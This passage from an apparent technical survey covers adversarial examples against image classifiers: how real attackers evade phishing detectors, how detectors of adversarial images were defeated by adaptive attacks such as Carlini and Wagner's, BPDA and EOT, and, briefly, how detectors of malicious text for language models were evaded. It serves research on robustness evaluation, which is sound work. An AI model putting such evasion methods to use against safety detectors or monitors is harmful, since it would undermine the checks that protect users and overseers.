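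The number of invalid images matters more than the exact ceiling, because excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Images with the wrong label therefore account for part of the apparent gap between machines and people on this benchmark, but most of the gap remains.

### What attackers do in practice

Gilmer and colleagues mostly reasoned from plausible scenarios. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers actually do. They searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

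They also studied a commercial system that uses image classifiers to detect phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers reviewed about half of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Some had left out the name or logo. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

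Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the use of gradients, because a finished page doesn't reveal how someone made it. Their sample also contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss a very good attack, which the detector would confidently classify as harmless.

Many attackers would struggle to get gradients. At Facebook, the classifier that examines a post's content is the last of four defences against spam. The earlier ones look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which defence caught it, and sending thousands of test posts is likely to trigger the check for automated activity. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detectors, whose gradients outsiders can't see.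 It also repeats the claim that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others rather than new observations.

The usual explanation is that simple tricks take fewer resources. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thought the resource-intensive part of an attack was building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not the optimisation.

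An attacker's effort is also hard to measure from outside. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but its two members took 42 days. Another contestant, working alone, achieved the same perfect score in 12 days with 608 queries. Under a threat model that limits only the number of queries, the slower attack would count as requiring less effort.

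This evidence comes from attackers who can still succeed by blurring a logo. Some may turn to more sophisticated methods if defenders learn to stop that. Still, the evidence suggests that a defence against gradient-based attacks alone would have stopped few of the attacks in the phishing sample. Carlini (2021) urged researchers to study real systems with realistic threat models, and noted that for malware "Lp perturbations don't matter".

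### Replies to the critique

In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, Catherine Olsson, writing as catherio (2019), agreed that most explanations of why adversarial examples are worrying take the threat too literally, but she considered the examples well worth studying as an unsolved research problem. They prove that classifiers can make obvious mistakes, so a system that is safe only if its classifier never makes one is not safe. This argument holds even if attackers don't have to be subtle. It may also hold without an attacker, because any process that tries thousands of inputs and keeps the ones that score best can find a model's mistakes by accident.

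Gilmer and colleagues also objected to small-norm defences as security measures because an attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. They call this the test set attack, and defences that lower ordinary accuracy make it easier. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images after adversarial training and 4.8% after ordinary training. At those rates, an attacker who submits random photographs would need about 8 tries on average to fool the adversarially trained network and 21 to fool the ordinary one.

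Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with this part. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method, for example, finds errors quickly and predictably. He proposed choosing between models based on how often attacks are expected.

The CIFAR-10 figures show how this works. The robust network misclassified 54.2% of images under twenty-step PGD. Suppose the ordinary network fails on every attacked image, and that all errors are equally costly. If q is the share of images that an attacker has altered, the robust network makes fewer errors when

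$$0.127(1-q) + 0.542q < 0.048(1-q) + q$$

which is true when q is above about 15%. For another defence, Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a threshold of 7.1%. The threshold would be lower if an attacker's errors did more damage than ordinary ones. It would mean little if the attackers didn't respect the budget.

Another defense of the small-norm problem is that it serves as a minimum test. Goodfellow and his co-authors originally meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. But this defense works only for small budgets. Once the ball contains images that people would label differently, a model has to misclassify those images to get a perfect score.

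Passing the test is also weak evidence of how a model behaves outside the ball. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied robust ImageNet classifiers on such images. They searched for inputs to an image generator that produced pictures two classifiers confidently placed in different classes, such as lion and race car. They made 1,008 pictures using pairs drawn from four classifiers, and ten people chose between the two classes for each picture.

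The four classifiers agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Each person agreed with the majority of the other people about 86% of the time. The classifiers' low average is partly due to the design. When two classifiers disagree about a picture with two possible answers, exactly one of them agrees with each person, so the four scores have to average about 50%. No classifier scored much higher than the others, although the design allowed it.

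Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that were more robust to small changes did not tend to agree more with people. This is better evidence that the solution hasn't carried over, though it comes from artificial pictures chosen to make similar models disagree.

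### Other ways to limit the attacker

One alternative is to drop the distance limit and ask people to judge the images. In 2018 Brown and colleagues proposed an "unrestricted adversarial examples" contest, in which a classifier has to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers may submit any image that people agree is clearly one or the other. The classifier may decline to answer, but it has to answer on most ordinary images and must never make a confident mistake. This solves the labelling problem, because people judge each altered image instead of assuming that it keeps its label. But that checking takes human work, and nobody can search the whole set of clear bird pictures or prove that a model is safe on it.

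Physical patches limit where the attacker can make changes instead of how large the changes are. Brown and colleagues had introduced the adversarial patch in 2017, a sticker that makes a classifier report a chosen object, such as a toaster, when it appears in a scene. To design the patch p, the attacker solves

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,t))\big]$$

where ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and A pastes the patch onto a photograph x at a position, size and angle given by t. The attacker averages over many photographs and placements so that the same patch will work in scenes they haven't seen. The patch is easy to notice, and its L_infinity norm can be as large as 1.

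An attacker who could put a bag over the sign has little reason to use a patch. A patch is more useful when the rest of the picture has to stay visible, for example when someone wants to get a banned image past a filter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models. A patch that makes a robot fail at its task and a backdoor that makes it follow an attacker's chosen path present different risks.

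Gilmer and colleagues suggested testing defences on families of changes that preserve content, and leaving some families out of training to see whether a defence works against unfamiliar ones. This is practical, but it doesn't guarantee much against an attacker who invents another family.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, kept a numerical limit but made it depend on the direction of the change. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. To find such directions for an image x, they draw lines from it to training images x̃ of other classes, using 50 representative images per class. The threat of a change δ is then

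$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle,\, 0)}{\beta\,\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{x}-x}{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2}$$

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance the change moves x towards x̃, and β is normally ½, so moving halfway to an image of another class gives a threat of at least 1. Suppose the only such image is 10 units away. A change of 4 units straight towards it has a threat of 4/5, or 0.8. A change of 4 units at right angles to that direction, or directly away from the image, has a threat of 0, although its L_2 norm is the same.

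Muthukumar and colleagues compared this measure with others on 150 kinds and strengths of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each applied to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted the corruptions as safe and replacing a photograph with one from another class as unsafe. No L_infinity limit could exclude the unsafe changes without also excluding many safe ones. Their measure could separate the unsafe changes from most of the corruptions, although it rated some severe fog and snow as dangerous. DreamSim, a neural network trained on people's judgments of similarity, did about as well, but attackers can fool such networks too.

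The new measure is also easy to use with existing attacks, because an attack like PGD can project a change back inside the limit. In an idealised version that uses the true class boundaries, a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly robust at a threshold of 1, so the conflict that Jacobsen and colleagues found disappears. The practical version has to estimate those boundaries from training images. Replacing a whole photograph is also much easier to recognise as unsafe than removing a tennis ball or adding a stroke to a digit.

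The measure also doesn't describe what an attacker can do. Muthukumar and colleagues count a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. If someone covers a stop sign with a bag, the camera image no longer shows a stop sign, so a classifier that detects none is correct under this definition, even if the car drives through the junction.

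## Detectors of adversarial artifacts and the attacks that optimise against them

By 2017 several groups were building detectors to reject altered images before a classifier could mislabel them. Detection looked easier than correct classification because a detector doesn't have to identify what the original image showed. It only has to find an artifact, a measurable trace that the attack leaves in the image or in the network's activations. The groups kept the small-change definition of adversarial examples, so none of this work covered larger changes such as a bag over a stop sign.

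### Low density and disagreement under dropout

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, and that an attack pushes an image out of that part. It proposes two ways to detect this.

One detector measures how typical an image is of the class the network assigns to it. Let φ(x) be the latent representation of x, here the activations of the last hidden layer. If the network labels x as t, the detector compares φ(x) with the activations of the training images X_t that have that label:

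$$\hat{K}(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 adds 0.37 to the sum and one at distance 3 adds about 0.0001. If the network classifies an image as a cat but the image's activations are far from those of the training cats, the density is low and the detector flags the image.

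The other detector uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network. Developers normally use it only in training. Feinman and colleagues left it on and ran each image through the network T = 50 times. If ŷ_i is the list of class probabilities from run i, the uncertainty is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i^\top \hat{y}_i - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i\Big)$$

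This is the total variance of the outputs. If two runs both give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, U is 0. If one run gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, U is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. High uncertainty can reveal an adversarial example that density would miss because the example lies close to the training images of the wrong class.

Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores and tested them against four kinds of attack. They reported an ROC-AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. ROC-AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. Half of the harmless images contained random noise, so a detector could not do well just by detecting noise.

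The paper's own results showed that an attack could evade the uncertainty measure without taking the detector into account. The attack kept going for a fixed number of steps after the network had changed its answer, which made the network's answers steadier than they were on natural images. On CIFAR-10, only 4% of the resulting images had higher uncertainty than the originals. The density measure still detected most of the adversarial images.

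### Adding the detector to the attack objective

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked both of these detectors and eight others. They began with an L_2 attack that they had published the year before. For a target label t, it minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here Z_i is the logit of class i, the score that the network later converts into a probability. The difference between the logits measures how far the target label's logit is below the highest of the others. With κ = 0, the loss reaches zero as soon as the two are equal, and from then on the attacker only tries to bring the image closer to the original. With a larger κ, the target's logit must exceed the others by a clear margin. As in the search by Szegedy and colleagues, the attacker adjusts the weight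 c by trial. If c is too small, the label doesn't change, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary.

Unlike PGD, which looks for the image with the highest loss within a fixed perturbation budget, this attack looks for the smallest change that works. The average size of that change therefore measures how much a defence hinders the attacker.

To get past the density detector, Carlini and Wagner added an evasion term:

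$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\big), \qquad \ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \hat{K}(x') - m,\; 0\big)$$

The threshold m is the median of −log K̂ over the training images. If m is 2, an image with a value of 7 has a penalty of 5, and an image with a value of 2 or less has none. The attacker gains nothing by making the image more typical than that. (The paper prints K̂ without the minus sign in the exponent, which would rate the least typical images as the most natural.)

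The median is a demanding threshold because a detector that used it would reject half of all natural images. The attack may therefore change images more than it would need to against a usable detector.

Carlini and Wagner solved the problem in two phases. First they ignored the detector and found an image that fooled the classifier. The detector usually flagged this image. They then used it as the starting point for minimising the full objective. Splitting the attack let them choose a separate value of c for each phase. To save computation, they estimated the density from 100 random training images.

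On MNIST, the mean L_2 distortion rose from 2.05 without the detector to 3.81 with it. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, this is an increase from 0.07 to 0.14 per pixel, which people can begin to notice. An attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, succeeded with the same distortion.

On CIFAR-10 the attacker didn't need the extra term, because the adversarial image already had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases. Feinman and colleagues had found that density fell for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they altered, but they used a different network and Carlini and Wagner's L_0 attack. The changes made by that attack had a mean L_2 norm of 2.70, more than ten times the usual size for the L_2 version. Low density therefore appears to depend on the attack and the network, and an attack that makes smaller changes could avoid it without being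 designed to.

### The badly scaled objective

The dropout detector did better at first. It caught 75% of the standard L_2 attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner tried to evade it by treating "adversarial" as one more class, with the logit

$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(1 + U(x) - \tau\big)\cdot \max_i Z_i(x)$$

where N is the number of real classes and τ is the detector's threshold. When U is above τ, this logit is normally the largest, so the combined classifier answers "adversarial". An attack that makes the combined classifier choose the target label should therefore beat the classifier and the detector together. In practice the detector still caught 60% of the images.

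The problem was the scale of U, which is computed from probabilities instead of logits. In a network with two classes, when the logits are equal, the probability of one class rises at a rate of about 0.25 per unit of its logit. When that class leads by 10, the rate is about 0.000045, more than 5,000 times lower. No single value of c balances the objective across that range. An evaluator who stopped here would have mistaken the weakness of the attack for robustness in the detector.

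The second attempt left U out of the objective. Carlini and Wagner fixed K random choices of which units to switch off, which gave them K ordinary networks, and averaged the misclassification loss over these:

$$\ell'(x') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

If enough sampled networks predict the target label, new ones probably will too, leaving little disagreement to detect. Later work generalised this averaging as expectation over transformation. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean distortion of 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, the latter about five times the CIFAR-10 baseline.

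A distortion of 1.1 is still hard to see. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by about five of the 255 brightness steps. But an average attack of this kind would exceed the limit in a threat model with an L_2 budget of 0.5. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, and they thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work.

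### A trace in the margins of MNIST

Another detector, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a sum of patterns and ranks the patterns by how much the training images vary along them. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images have more weight on the lowest-ranked patterns than natural images do. Carlini and Wagner saw the same difference on MNIST and looked for the cause.

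MNIST digits sit in the middle of a 28 by 28 frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly 0. The last 74 of the 784 principal components consist mostly of these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An ordinary attack may change any pixel and tends to leave faint grey marks in the border, which the detector was picking up.

CIFAR-10 photographs have no such blank border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on them. On MNIST, they evaded the detector by allowing changes only along the higher-ranked patterns. The difference originally detected on MNIST was real, but it came from the dataset's blank margins and an attack that was not designed to avoid them.

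The same question applies to newer artifacts. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a change to an image grows from one layer of a network to the next. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, the growth exceeded a normal reference level at some layer for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly transformed ones. This evidence is much broader than the MNIST margins, but it doesn't show whether an attack needs abrupt growth to change the label or could spread the growth over many layers if its objective penalised jumps.

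### Results for all ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner first tested nine of the ten defences against their standard attack, which did not account for the defence. Where that attack failed, they designed another. For the remaining defence, a classifier that takes only the top PCA patterns as input, they started with an attack designed for it. The distances below are mean L_2 norms.

| What the defence uses | Standard attack | Attack designed for the defence |
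|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class | Detects 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeds; distance rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| A second network that examines the image | Detects 98% on MNIST | Always succeeds; distance rises from 2.05 to 2.31 |
| A second network that examines inner layers | Detects 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeds; distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| PCA of the image | Works on MNIST but not CIFAR-10 | Succeeds by avoiding the low-ranked patterns |
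| A classifier that sees only the top PCA patterns | Not tested | Easier to fool than an ordinary image network |
| PCA of inner layers | First stage detects 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Not needed |
| A statistical comparison of two sets of images | Finds no difference, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
| Density in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST but not CIFAR-10 | Succeeds; MNIST distance rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
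| Disagreement under dropout | Detects 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; MNIST distance rises from 2.05 to 3.68 |
| Blurring the image before classification | Undoes 80% of weak attacks on MNIST | Succeeds with no increase in distance |

Even against the standard attack, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed. The network that examines inner layers had caught 99% of images from two simpler attacks, including the fast gradient sign method. Against the stronger standard attack, it caught 81% and would have rejected more than a quarter of natural images.

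### Combining weak detectors

One detector might catch an adversarial image that another misses, so a defender could run several and reject any image that at least one flags. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues tested this defense on CIFAR-10 with the two second-network detectors and the density detector. They put the highest of the three scores into the attack objective. The mean distortion rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, and the changes were still imperceptible.

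To find out why the combination added so little, they tested images designed to beat one detector on the others. Images designed to beat either of the second networks got past the density detector more than 90% of the time and the other second network about half of the time. Images designed to beat the density detector fooled the second networks only 18% and 21% of the time. So the three detectors overlapped only partly, but that didn't help the defender much, because an attacker who knows about all three can optimise against them together.

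He et al. also attacked feature squeezing, which combines two components that are meant to complement each other. Rounding the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The detector flags an image if the network's answers for the original, rounded and smoothed versions differ too much. On MNIST, the attack needed a mean distortion of 4.76 against the combination, 3.86 against rounding alone and 1.38 with no defence.

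On CIFAR-10 the corresponding figures were 0.601, 0.945 and 0.214. Adding a second component is unlikely to have made the defence easier to beat. The distance an attack finds is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, and the search against rounding alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked, because rounding leaves the attacker with no useful gradient.

### Satisfying two constraints at once

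These attacks work because most detectors, like classifiers, are differentiable functions of the image. The attacker can therefore compute which pixel changes lower the detector's score, just as they do to raise the classifier's error. A detector adds a constraint to the search, but in these experiments there was nearly always an image close to the original that met every constraint.

An attack that must both fool the classifier and evade the detector is hard to balance. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, pointed out that minimising a weighted sum of the classifier and detector losses can waste the perturbation budget, because the attack may push the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right answer. The best weight can also change during the search.

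Their simpler remedy is to work on one goal at a time. If the classifier doesn't yet give the target label, the attack takes a step toward that label. Otherwise, it takes a step to lower the detector's score. But a step toward one goal can undo progress on the other, so a second version removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. Suppose the best step for changing the label is (3, 4), and only movement along the first coordinate affects the detector. The attack then takes the step (0, 4).

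Bryniarski and colleagues used these methods on four previously unbroken detectors. They reduced the accuracy of every protected classifier to 0%, while the detectors did worse than random guessing. One of the four plants weaknesses in the classifier to steer attacks towards easily recognised patterns. Its inventors had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the new attack succeeded every time with the same budget. The CIFAR-10 attacks took a few minutes on a single graphics processor, so computation is a small obstacle for an attacker who knows the detector.

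### How much easier detection can be

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector would also give the defender a good classifier. Suppose that a detector accepts a photograph x of a cat and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε. The defender can then classify any altered image x̂ within ε/2 of x as follows:

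1. If the detector accepts x̂, use the label it gives.
2. If not, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always finds an input, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the label must be "cat". A detector that is robust at ε therefore yields a classifier that is robust at ε/2.

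The search is far too slow to use on neural networks. The proof doesn't rule out good detectors, since a classifier with unlimited computation might be very robust. Tramèr argued, however, that robustness seems to be limited more by data than by computation, and that nobody knows how to use a slower classifier to gain more of it. On this view, a claim to detect attacks at 8/255 deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to classify correctly at 4/255.

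In one study of 14 published detectors, the results claimed for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector was claimed to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L_2 perturbations of up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against perturbations half that size (1.45), where the best existing classifier achieved 30%. Most of the inventors had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not optimised to evade them.

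Under the theorem, detectors could withstand perturbations up to twice as large as classifiers can, and certified defences come close to this limit. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and a detector with 37% at 8/255.

### Detectors trained against adaptive attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked four standard detectors using the detectors' own scores, with an L_infinity budget of 8/255. On three datasets, 97% to 100% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the detector.

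They then built a detector from a copy of the classifier, which they call a verifier, and trained it to give the correct label to images designed to fool both networks. The original classifier still supplies the answer, and the system rejects an image if the verifier gives that answer too low a probability. They set the threshold to reject about 5% of natural images. The same kind of attack got past the detector 51% to 57% of the time. When the detector had not been trained on adaptive attacks, the figure on CIFAR-10 was 99.8%.

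This is a large improvement, though more than half of the successful attacks still escape detection. The method is also close to adversarial training, except that the robust network is placed beside the classifier instead of replacing it. The verifier's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 85.7%, compared with 93.4% for the classifier, a loss typical of adversarial training. This arrangement keeps the classifier's accuracy on the images that the system accepts.

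The detector's protection depended on the attack's norm. Against an L_2 attack with a budget of 3.0, it missed about 95% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but only 38% on STL-10, another set of photographs. Image size may explain part of this difference. An L_infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L_2 norm of at most 1.74 on a 32 by 32 colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which is well below 3.0. STL-10 images are normally 96 by 96, which raises that maximum to 5.2.

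Some recent results are more favourable to detectors. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that checks whether the outputs of different models are consistent. It kept an ROC-AUC of 95% against an attack that gave heavy weight to making the outputs agree. But that attack comes from the same paper, and it balances two losses with a single weight, the approach that Bryniarski and colleagues found unreliable.

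Adversarial patches may leave a trace that is harder to remove. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares defences under adaptive attack and finds that the patch detector PAD was largely unaffected, while another, SAC, was easy to bypass. It attributes this to some defences relying on features that a patch cannot lose without becoming less effective. By contrast, the attacker lost little by removing the marks in the MNIST margins. Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not a true distance.

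### When the attacker has to commit first

In all the successful evasions above, the attacker acted after the defender had chosen a detector. Gilmer and colleagues noted that an attack method that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which a detector can learn to recognise. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the network with an extra class detected 98.5% of MNIST attacks aimed at the unprotected classifier but none of those aimed at the network itself.

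A website might benefit from rescanning old uploads with a new detector, since the people who posted them can no longer alter the files. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested their detector in a comparable setting, with attacks that targeted only the classifier. It did better on average than 15 other detectors on all four networks they tried. Those results are relevant to a defender whose opponents can no longer change their attacks, but they don't show how well the detector would work against opponents who could adapt to it.

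Keeping the detector's parameters secret does not stop an attacker from optimising against it. Carlini and Wagner attacked a network that has an extra class for adversarial images by using a substitute trained the same way on different data. The resulting images fooled the real network 98% of the time, with a mean distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same procedure against an undefended network.

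Detectors of malicious text for language models can also be evaded. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past three of the four detectors they tested more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. They still considered such detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Stateful detectors keep a history of queries to catch an attacker preparing an attack. A black-box attacker often has to send many similar images to learn how the model responds. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack called OARS still beat such a detector, but only by adding a substantial amount of noise. The paper argues that this defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack. But some attackers, such as a phisher willing to blur a logo, don't need the change to be small.

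## Thirteen defences that failed retesting, and how robustness is now evaluated

Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector often failed because its objective was badly scaled. Other attacks fail because the defence makes gradients useless to them without removing the adversarial examples, an effect called gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the classifier. Values of 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so a slight change has no effect and the gradient is zero. A gradient-based attack such as PGD then has no direction to follow. But the attacker can still move the value to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5 and may change the label.

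### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without proving it. Seven of the nine methods relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking inherent in a defence's design. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within each paper's threat model.

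Researchers found three ways a defence can hide useful gradients from an attacker. Gradients can be "shattered", meaning nonexistent or wrong, because of numerical errors or a step like rounding. They can be random if the defence makes random choices each time it runs. They can also vanish or explode when a defence repeats a computation many times. If each of 50 repetitions halves the gradient, only about 10⁻¹⁵ of it remains.

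For shattered gradients they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Many defences apply a preprocessing step g to the image and pass the result to an ordinary classifier f. The step g is meant to remove the attacker's change while leaving the picture much the same, so g(x) is close to x. The attacker runs the real g when computing the output, but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

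$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In the rounding example, suppose the score for the wrong label is five times the rounded value. At 0.43 the true gradient is 0. BPDA rounds to 0.4, ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, and gets 5. The attacker therefore raises the value, and once it passes 0.45 the score jumps from 2 to 2.5.

If g changes the image more, the attacker can replace it with any smooth function that behaves similarly, but should do so only when computing the gradient. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. When Athalye and colleagues also used the replacement to compute the output, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another.

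For random defences they used expectation over transformation, or EOT, the averaging that Carlini and Wagner had applied to dropout. If the defence applies a random transformation t to each image, the attacker averages the gradient over many samples:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

A gradient computed for one random shift of the image may be useless for the next, but the average gradient over many shifts points in a direction that works for most of them.

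Vanishing gradients arise, for example, when a defence runs a long optimisation to make each image more like a natural one. The attacker can write the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that it produces only images that the optimisation does not change. The attacker then searches over z without computing a gradient through the optimisation.

These methods reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven defences, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training. One of them, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, which agreed with their claim.

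### Retesting defences that had faced adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the specific defence it targets. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no papers on defences reported one in 2017, about a third did by 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether better testing had produced better defences, Tramèr and colleagues retested thirteen defences from recent leading conferences. Most had already faced some kind of adaptive attack, but the new attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below the claimed figures.

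Tramèr and colleagues picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail. But if a defence survives an adaptive attack by its own inventors, that is weak evidence that it works. Many inventors had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, unlike Athalye and colleagues.

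One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), is designed to mask gradients. In each layer, it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 100, the unit ranked 100th has an activation of 0.70, and the next has 0.69. A tiny change to the image can swap their ranks. One unit then drops from about 0.70 to 0 while the other jumps from 0 to about 0.70, and these jumps carry through to later layers.

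The inventors reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for an ordinary network with k-WTA, and 50.0% for one that also had adversarial training. They had tested with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with images designed to fool a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such images often don't fool the original network. The best attacks of this kind usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

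Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Plots of the loss close to an image showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%, so the gradient described only the stretch where it was computed. They therefore estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. With 100 steps of this attack, accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

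So k-WTA had made adversarial training much less effective. Adversarial training only helps if the attack used in training finds strong adversarial examples, and k-WTA had also kept that attack from finding them.

### A detector that caught the wrong kind of confidence

*The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 paper by Roth and colleagues, proposed a detector that adds random noise ν to an image and measures how the logits change. If the network predicts class y, the detector computes the following for every other class i:

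$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \big(z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[z_y(x+\nu) - z_i(x+\nu)\big]$$

This is the lead of the predicted class without noise, minus its average lead with noise. The detector rejects the image if the lead drops too much. Some made-up numbers show why it works on standard attacks:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photograph | 8 | 7 | 1 |
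| PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| An attack that seeks the smallest change | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 30 | 10 |

PGD makes the network far more confident than it is on natural images, so its confidence can drop a long way. An attack that seeks the smallest change stops just across the boundary between two classes, where noise easily pushes the image back. Roth and colleagues had also tried combining PGD with EOT, which makes the label stay the same when noise is added but still leaves the confidence without noise abnormally high.

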